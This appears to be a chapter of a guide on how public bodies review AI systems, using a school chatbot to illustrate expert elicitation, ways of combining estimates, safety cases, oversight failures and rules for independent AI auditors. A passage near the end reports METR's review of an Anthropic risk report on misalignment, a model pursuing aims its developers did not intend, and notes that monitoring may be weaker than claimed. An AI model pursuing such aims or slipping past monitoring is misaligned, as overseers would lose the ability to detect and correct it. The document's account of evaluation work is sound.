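1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the background material and makes a first estimate alone, with written reasons.
2. **Discuss.** The group talks about where its estimates differ and why.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately makes a second estimate, which may be the same as the first.
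4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second estimates.

To reduce overconfidence, the protocol asks each expert for the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies in that range. The group doesn't have to agree. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the group's discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking. When Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol on questions about the Great Barrier Reef, estimates generally improved after discussion.

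The same study of benchmark data used IDEA to find out what a test score might mean in practice. Cybersecurity experts saw the hardest task that an imaginary AI model could solve in Cybench, a set of security challenges, and then estimated the probability that a criminal group with access to the model would succeed in developing and using malware.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) extended this approach to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, it estimates yearly damage by multiplying four quantities. With invented numbers:

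100 groups × 10 attempts each × 2% success × $50,000 = $1 million a year

If AI raises the success rate to 4 per cent, the damage doubles. Breaking a question into parts lets experts use historical data for some of them, and lets a critic see which part is doubtful. But experts still have to estimate how a benchmark score relates to the success rate, and nobody can yet check those estimates against outcomes.

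Expert panels are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models instead. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites research in which models forecast events almost as accurately as human crowds. Such models would give the district a cheap second opinion. However, ten copies of one model are likely to share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people with different backgrounds.

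### Combining the estimates

Suppose three experts estimate the probability that the chatbot will cause serious harm to a pupil this year at 2, 5 and 20 per cent. The average is 9 per cent and the median, or middle value, is 5 per cent. Statisticians often average the log-odds instead. The odds corresponding to the three estimates are 1 to 49, 1 to 19 and 1 to 4, and averaging their logarithms comes to the same thing as taking a cube root:

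∛(49 × 19 × 4) = ∛3,724 ≈ 15.5

The combined odds are therefore 1 to 15.5, a probability of about 6 per cent. If the board had decided to reject anything above 7 per cent, the chatbot would fail under the average but pass under the other two methods.

None of these methods is always right. The plain average suits a case in which one expert is probably right and nobody knows which. Averaging log-odds reduces the influence of a lone high estimate but gives a lot of influence to anyone who is almost certain that nothing will go wrong. If the most optimistic expert said 0.01 per cent instead of 2, the log-odds result would fall from 6 per cent to about 1, while the average would fall only to 8.3 and the median would stay at 5. The median ignores how extreme the other estimates are, even if the expert who said 20 per cent has the best reasons.

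The statistician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by their record. The organisers first ask questions whose answers they know but the experts don't. For the attendance tool, they might ask how many of last year's 120 fines parents appealed against. For each question, experts give a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the answer. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain the answer about 18 times. An expert whose ranges contain it only 9 times is badly overconfident and may get no weight at all. Anyone could score well by giving very wide ranges, so the method also rewards narrow ones.

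If the expert who said 20 per cent earned 60 per cent of the weight and the others 20 per cent each, the combined estimate would be 13.4 per cent. In tests on past studies, Cooke and colleagues have usually found that such weights do better than equal ones, though the advantage is smaller on questions that were not used to set the weights. The method also depends on finding test questions that resemble the real one, because an expert who is good at estimating how many parents appeal may know nothing about chatbots.

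The board should choose the method before it sees any estimates, or people will be tempted to pick the one that gives the answer they want. It should also see the individual estimates and ask about any that stand out. If the expert who said 20 per cent knows that the messaging service cuts off long messages, the district should fix the service and ask all three experts for new estimates.

### From findings to a decision

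The review team must now present its evidence in a form the board can examine. Industries such as nuclear power use a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim should be narrow, for example that the chatbot is acceptably safe for pupils aged 14 and over who write in English, as long as a counsellor is on call. The team then breaks this claim into smaller ones and records the evidence and remaining doubts for each.

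| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot responds safely when pupils mention self-harm | No failures in 3,000 varied messages | Pupils may use hints that no tester thought of |
| A counsellor answers alerts within 15 minutes | The counsellor answered 40 of 40 surprise trials in time | None of the trials was in the holidays |
| The district may store the messages | A lawyer's written opinion | The opinion assumes deletion after 30 days, but the supplier keeps messages for 90 |
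| Pupils will still go to counsellors | 340 of 400 pupils said they would | People often predict their own behaviour badly |

The storage problem must stop the launch, however well the chatbot did in the tests. The supplier has to change the setting, and the lawyer has to confirm that the change is enough. The other doubts are matters of degree, so the board can accept them, ask for more evidence or limit how the chatbot is used.

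A team that has spent months building a safety case tends to look for evidence that supports it. Kahneman and Klein recommend a "premortem" to counter this. The team imagines that the project has been a disaster, and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. The facilitator then collects a reason from each person, starting with the leader. People find more faults when they assume the project has already failed, and nobody seems disloyal for mentioning one.

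Some disagreements will remain. Suppose the staff member responsible for child protection still believes pupils will stop coming to counsellors. The record should include this objection in that person's own words, along with what would show it was right, such as visits to counsellors falling by a fifth from last autumn. The board can approve the chatbot anyway and make that fall a reason to reopen the review.

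An approval of this kind might read as follows:

- **Use:** pupils aged 14 and over, in English, in term time.
- **Conditions:** the supplier deletes messages after 30 days, and a counsellor is on call whenever the chatbot is available.
- **Expiry:** 31 July. If the board does not renew the approval, the district switches the chatbot off.
- **Triggers for a new review:** a new version of the model, a new language or age group, or a fall of a fifth in visits to counsellors.
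- **Immediate suspension:** any reply that encourages self-harm, or a week without a counsellor on call.

The expiry date matters because systems otherwise stay in use by default. When it arrives, the people who want the chatbot must make the case for it again. Triggers based on counts should be set high enough that chance alone rarely sets them off. If the board accepts an average of two needless referrals a month, a month with four will occur fairly often by chance, but six or more should occur in less than 2 per cent of months. Six is therefore a sensible threshold for another review.

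### How review becomes a formality

A panel can complete all this paperwork without seriously considering a refusal, and the counsellor on call can approve whatever the chatbot recommends. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found evidence suggesting that people cannot do the oversight the policies expect. It also found that the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms, because a human overseer gives a false sense of security and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility.

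One cause is automation bias, the tendency to become passive and less watchful when a machine is in charge. Another may be the risk of blame. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge risks, since a judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice is easier to blame if the release goes wrong than one who followed it.

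The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study seem to have had the opposite problem, since they overruled the algorithm often and mostly for the worse. People may have both problems, following a tool when it is wrong and overruling it when it is right, so how often they overrule it is weak evidence of whether oversight works.

Suppose the district gives two attendance officers the same 1,000 flags, of which 950 are correct and 50 are planted mistakes. Each officer rejects 60. One catches 45 of the mistakes and wrongly rejects 15 correct flags. The other catches 3 and wrongly rejects 57, as someone choosing at random would on average. Both override logs would show a rate of 6 per cent. The ICO suggests similar exercises, in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

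Time pressure makes both problems worse. The ICO expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload, suitable training and enough independence to influence senior decisions. It also suggests having a fallback, such as a return to manual work, if the system proves unfit. Without one, reviewers may be entitled to reject the system but unable to do so in practice. For example, if the district has already dismissed two counsellors in anticipation of the chatbot, it can't easily switch the chatbot off.

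Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that any human oversight they propose will work. The public would then review both through a democratic process before the agency could go ahead. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, which is better than assuming that an overseer will catch the mistakes. But Green's two stages can also become a formality. In Amsterdam, a data protection officer, an official commission and a consultancy all approved Smart Check, and most of the city council learned of it only when the pilot was about to start.

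A panel that has approved all of its last 40 projects may have seen 40 good projects, or it may not be reviewing them carefully. To find out, the district could check how many projects changed because of the review and how long before the planned launch the panel received each file. It could also arrange with the chair to put a serious fault into the next file, such as a test that used the wrong version of the chatbot, and see whether anyone on the panel notices.

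## Professional standards for reviewers

The district can test its own panel by planting a fault in a file, but it can't test a finished review in this way, such as a test report that the chatbot's supplier sends with its offer. Before relying on that report, the board needs to know whether the reviewers understood the subject, whether they had a reason to please the supplier, and how much the supplier let them see. It also needs an account of their method, and someone to hold responsible if the work was careless. Accountants have had professional rules on these matters for decades, but reviewers of AI systems have few, and many of the newest are voluntary or not yet in force.

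### What an ISO certificate covers

Suppose the supplier shows the board a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for a company's AI management system, which includes the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks that govern its AI work. An auditor interviews staff and examines records, and can award the certificate without sending the chatbot a message. The certificate is decent evidence that the supplier would log and follow up a complaint about an unsafe reply, but almost no evidence of how the chatbot answers a fourteen-year-old in Farsi. The board should also read the scope printed on the certificate, because it may cover a different product.

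A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, deals with impact assessments, but it is only guidance, so a company can't get a certificate for following it.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to anyone who certifies management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for those who certify AI management systems. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier may not also sell its clients advice on their management systems. Its auditors must understand both auditing and the client's line of business, and it must have insurance or reserves to cover its liabilities. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, checks certifiers against these rules and accredits those that meet them. A supplier's certificate may be worth very little if the certifier is unaccredited.

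### EU rules for assessors

The EU AI Act is more demanding of "notified bodies", the organisations that governments designate to check certain high-risk systems before sale. Article 31 requires them to have technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI. Those staff and their managers may not take part in designing, selling or using the systems they assess, or work as consultants on them. Notified bodies need liability insurance unless the state accepts liability. The Act also gives them access to the training and test data and, if they have exhausted other ways of checking, to the trained model.

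These rules have applied since August 2025, but the postponement to December 2027 covers most of the systems that notified bodies might check, including biometric ones. Even then, the EU's most thorough rules for assessors will cover a small share of the systems it considers high-risk, because notified bodies will check few of them. The Act lets developers of recruitment and welfare software do the check themselves, and developers of biometric software need a notified body only if they have not fully applied the recognised technical standards.

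The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most powerful general-purpose models, wants to score outside evaluators on qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. According to its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published that October, evaluators should have domain expertise and the skills to assess systemic risks, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence, which are probably the hardest to write. An evaluator that gets 5 per cent of its income from one developer is more independent than one that gets 60 per cent, but any cut-off between them is a judgement. The Office describes its position as provisional.

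### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. The AI Evaluator Forum, which represents independent evaluators, responded with an open letter. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

- The evaluator has no owner or governor among the AI companies, no other significant business with them, and no payment that depends on its findings.
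- Each company admits several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may hold back only material that would harm interests such as security or privacy, and only for a limited time.
- The company may not punish an unflattering finding, for example with a lawsuit, and the evaluator's funding has to survive one.
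- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work.

The letter also cites AEF-1, a standard set of terms that some evaluators already use. Many signatories run evaluation organisations that would gain work if companies accepted the conditions, although they signed in a personal capacity.

The last condition makes the first harder to keep. An evaluator who works beside the company's engineers for six months will learn far more than one who receives a folder of documents, but may also come to like the engineers and hope to join them. None of the five conditions covers evaluators who later take a job at the company.

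Eleven days after the letter, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) describes its four layers. Companies monitor their models during training and use, a separate internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent directors receives all the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

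The arrangement resembles the way large companies handle their accounts, and it gives evaluators a definite place to report bad findings, but it creates no legal duty. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The accord allows for the steps to become law later.

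The accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do the work, but the criticism is correct and readers can check it against the accord's two pages.

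### California's two laws

California has started to write the missing definitions. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, requires a state agency to decide by January 2028 how an auditor can be designated an "independent verification organisation". Under the law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether applicants can assess risks, employ people with enough technical expertise, and reach conclusions free from the control of the company they assess. A company may pay its assessor at market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. The agency must also have procedures for suspending an organisation that misleads it, keeps poor records or has a conflict of interest.

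No company has to hire one of these organisations. The law's effect may come mainly through the courts. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Earlier versions of the bill would have given companies much more legal protection. In April 2025 it offered civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Another early version, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises, would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Either rule would have made a lenient certifier very valuable to developers. The final wording is better because a court can consider how good the audit was.

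The second law, AB 1405, applies to individual auditors and firms. From January 2029, they must join a public register before selling or carrying out an AI audit covered by the law, and anyone can report misconduct through the register. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must sign and date a statement that they followed the law, and may not retaliate against whistleblowers on their staff. Breaking the rules can lead to removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General. Registration requires a fee and disclosures, but the digest mentions no examination, so being registered will not show that an auditor is competent.

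One independence rule became looser. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. According to the digest of the final law, auditors may not seek or accept such a job while they are taking part in the audit. A broader rule still excludes auditors whose relationships with the company could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the requirements if they meet certain conditions, and their own licensing board investigates complaints against them.

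The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, includes a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. The US Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Young and Cantwell, concentrates on standards, metrics and evaluation tools. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three more recent proposals that go further and would set up a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of these proposals is law.

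### What reviewers have to know

The table compares what these rules require of reviewers.

| Rules | Knowledge | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1, for certifiers | Auditing, management systems and the client's line of business | No advising clients on their management systems |
| EU AI Act, for notified bodies | Technical, legal and scientific, for the relevant types of AI | No part in designing, selling or using the system |
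| EU AI Office's proposal | Domain expertise and evaluation skills | No managerial, financial or operational influence |
| California's SB 813 | Risk assessment and "sufficient technical expertise" | The company may pay, but not according to the result |
| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | Technical expertise in each priority risk area | No other significant business with the company |
| White House accord | Not defined | Required but not defined |

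Technical skill appears in most rows and legal knowledge in only one. "Domain expertise" in the AI Office's proposal presumably means knowledge of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, since the proposal concerns systemic risk. Knowledge of society hardly appears. The European Commission mentions it in the rules for its scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. But those rules require "scientific, sociotechnical or technical expertise", so a member can qualify on technical knowledge alone.

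A plan described in a California Assembly analysis would have included more viewpoints by making a commission responsible for the standards, with members including a workers' representative, the Attorney General and the head of the accountancy board. The legislature dropped the commission, and the final law instead requires working groups that include engineers from competing companies and AI safety experts. It lists consumer, labour and civil society groups among those the agency may consult.

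An evaluator could therefore satisfy every row of the table without employing a school counsellor or anyone who speaks Farsi. That is understandable in rules for general-purpose models, because evaluators can't represent every place where people will use the models. But the district must ask who did the work and what they know, and supply any missing expertise itself.

### Building a profession

Britain has the most developed plan for turning AI review into a profession. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024. Third-party assessors, who neither built nor deploy the systems they examine, are a fairly small part of that market. The roadmap proposed a consortium to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework,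 followed by certification for individual practitioners. It also proposed a fund for new assurance methods.

The consortium, led by BCS, the professional body for computing in Britain, began work in June 2026. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (techUK, 2026) lists the code and the skills framework among the consortium's first-year tasks. Certification would come later. BCS sells professional qualifications, and techUK, which runs the consortium's industry group, represents companies that build, buy and use AI. Both have useful experience, but also a stake in what the profession will require.

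The government's website now labels the roadmap as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government. The programme was still running at its first anniversary, when, according to techUK's *One year on*, the fund was opening for applications. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) puts the fund at £11 million. It is less clear whether the present government will proceed with certification, the part that would give buyers something to check.

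Reviewers can already get certified. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, launched a certificate in AI auditing in 2025 for people who hold a recognised audit qualification. An examination of this kind can show that someone knows the vocabulary and the usual procedures, but not whether they would notice, for example, that a school's attendance tool had flagged sixty pupils for being absent at Eid.

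### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's experience with hiring software is a test of whether rules requiring independent audits work. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using some automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

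The audit centres on one calculation. Suppose software shortlists 160 of 400 white applicants and 24 of 100 Black applicants:

impact ratio = (24 ÷ 100) ÷ (160 ÷ 400) = 24% ÷ 40% = 0.60

If an employer's software shortlists Black applicants at 60 per cent of the rate for white applicants, New York City's Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish that ratio. The law sets no minimum, so the employer can keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The required audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, and it doesn't test whether the software picks good employees. The city's rules define an auditor's independence in some detail but require no particular qualification.

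The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a human decision. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this definition, so one whose recruiters nearly always accept the top-scoring candidates can still maintain that the score is just one factor among several.

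Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested the results in *Null Compliance* (2024). Student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Fewer than one employer in twenty had published an audit, but outsiders could not tell which of the others used a covered tool, so this figure is not a compliance rate. Some may have broken the law, while others may have had no such software or decided that theirs was exempt.

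The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department responsible for enforcement had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. To avoid this outcome, a city could require every employer that uses hiring software to declare it, including those that consider themselves exempt.

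### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

Expert reviewers with good access can do much more than calculate a ratio. On 20 October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a review of part of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it depends on them for access. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

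METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A reader who saw only that METR agreed would miss the most important finding. The conclusion may hold for the next model if safeguards keep the risk low, but if the risk is low because of the models' limited ability, the conclusion will no longer hold once they improve. A pass or fail verdict could not have conveyed this difference, which is a good argument for publishing reviewers' reasons in full.

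METR saw examples that were left out of the public version, and they led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't check this and have to trust METR's competence and independence, so rules about reviewers matter most when evidence is withheld. METR did at least tell readers that the withheld examples made its assessment less favourable, and any reviewer can say whether hidden evidence helps or hurts a conclusion without revealing a secret. SB 813 contains another useful rule. Designated organisations that redact their annual reports to the state must describe and justify what they removed, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years.

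### Whether to accredit reviewers now

Some evaluators want official recognition soon. BABL AI, a company that sells AI audits, supports compulsory registration (Werner, 2025, *BABL AI Supports California’s Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*). Registration would give such a company official standing and make business harder for less scrupulous rivals, which could benefit the public as well as BABL AI.

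Opponents of accreditation think there are not yet adequate standards to accredit reviewers against. At a 2025 hearing on AB 1405, California's Chamber of Commerce called registering AI auditors premature because there were no agreed audit standards, according to an AI-generated summary, Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025). The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a 2024 paper by researchers without that interest, also found no standards for the quality of evaluations of general-purpose models. If a state accredits people for carrying out a weak method correctly, their reports will look more reliable than they are, and the method may become harder to improve once a profession has trained in it.

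Regulators could resolve much of the disagreement by treating reviewers' conduct and skill separately. They could already ban fees that depend on the result and require reviewers to disclose conflicts of interest, keep records and carry insurance, because none of these rules relies on a theory of how to test a chatbot.

Skill is harder to certify, but regulators could test it directly for some tasks. They could plant 20 faults in a chatbot and pass any evaluator who finds at least 15. If all the faults are equally hard to find, and finding one does not affect the chance of finding another, an evaluator who typically catches 90 per cent of such faults would pass about 99 per cent of the time, and one who typically catches half would pass about 2 per cent. Regulators would need new faults for each round, and certificates should state the kind of system and the languages they cover.

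There is no agreed list of right answers on whether the district should use the chatbot at all, so reviewers' judgement on that question cannot be tested against one. A profession can still require its members to say whom they consulted, what objections they heard and why they rejected them.

### Who should pay

Rules about fees don't remove every incentive to please the company. SB 813 forbids a company to pay more for a favourable report, but the company can still hire someone else next year. In an interview in Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." An evaluator that charges nothing has the same incentive if it needs the company's permission to return.

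Government evaluators don't need a fee from the company whose models they test. In May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may provide versions with reduced safeguards so that officials can see what the models can do. But officials can lose this access when an agreement ends, and a government that wants its AI industry to grow also has an interest in the results. The center's work also concentrates on national security, so it won't test products such as a school's Farsi chatbot.

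Public evaluators therefore seem best suited to the few models on which thousands of products depend, especially where the tests involve secrets. Private evaluators could sensibly continue to review everything else, but the company under review should not choose them. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the evaluator. The fund would also partly provide the secure funding that the Evaluator Forum wants.

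The district can act without waiting for such a fund, by joining with a few neighbouring districts to hire an evaluator and making the supplier's cooperation a condition of the purchase. The districts may still be biased, because some of their officials may already have promised the chatbot to parents. The contract should therefore fix the fee in advance, regardless of the findings, and let the evaluator publish the findings even if every district objects.
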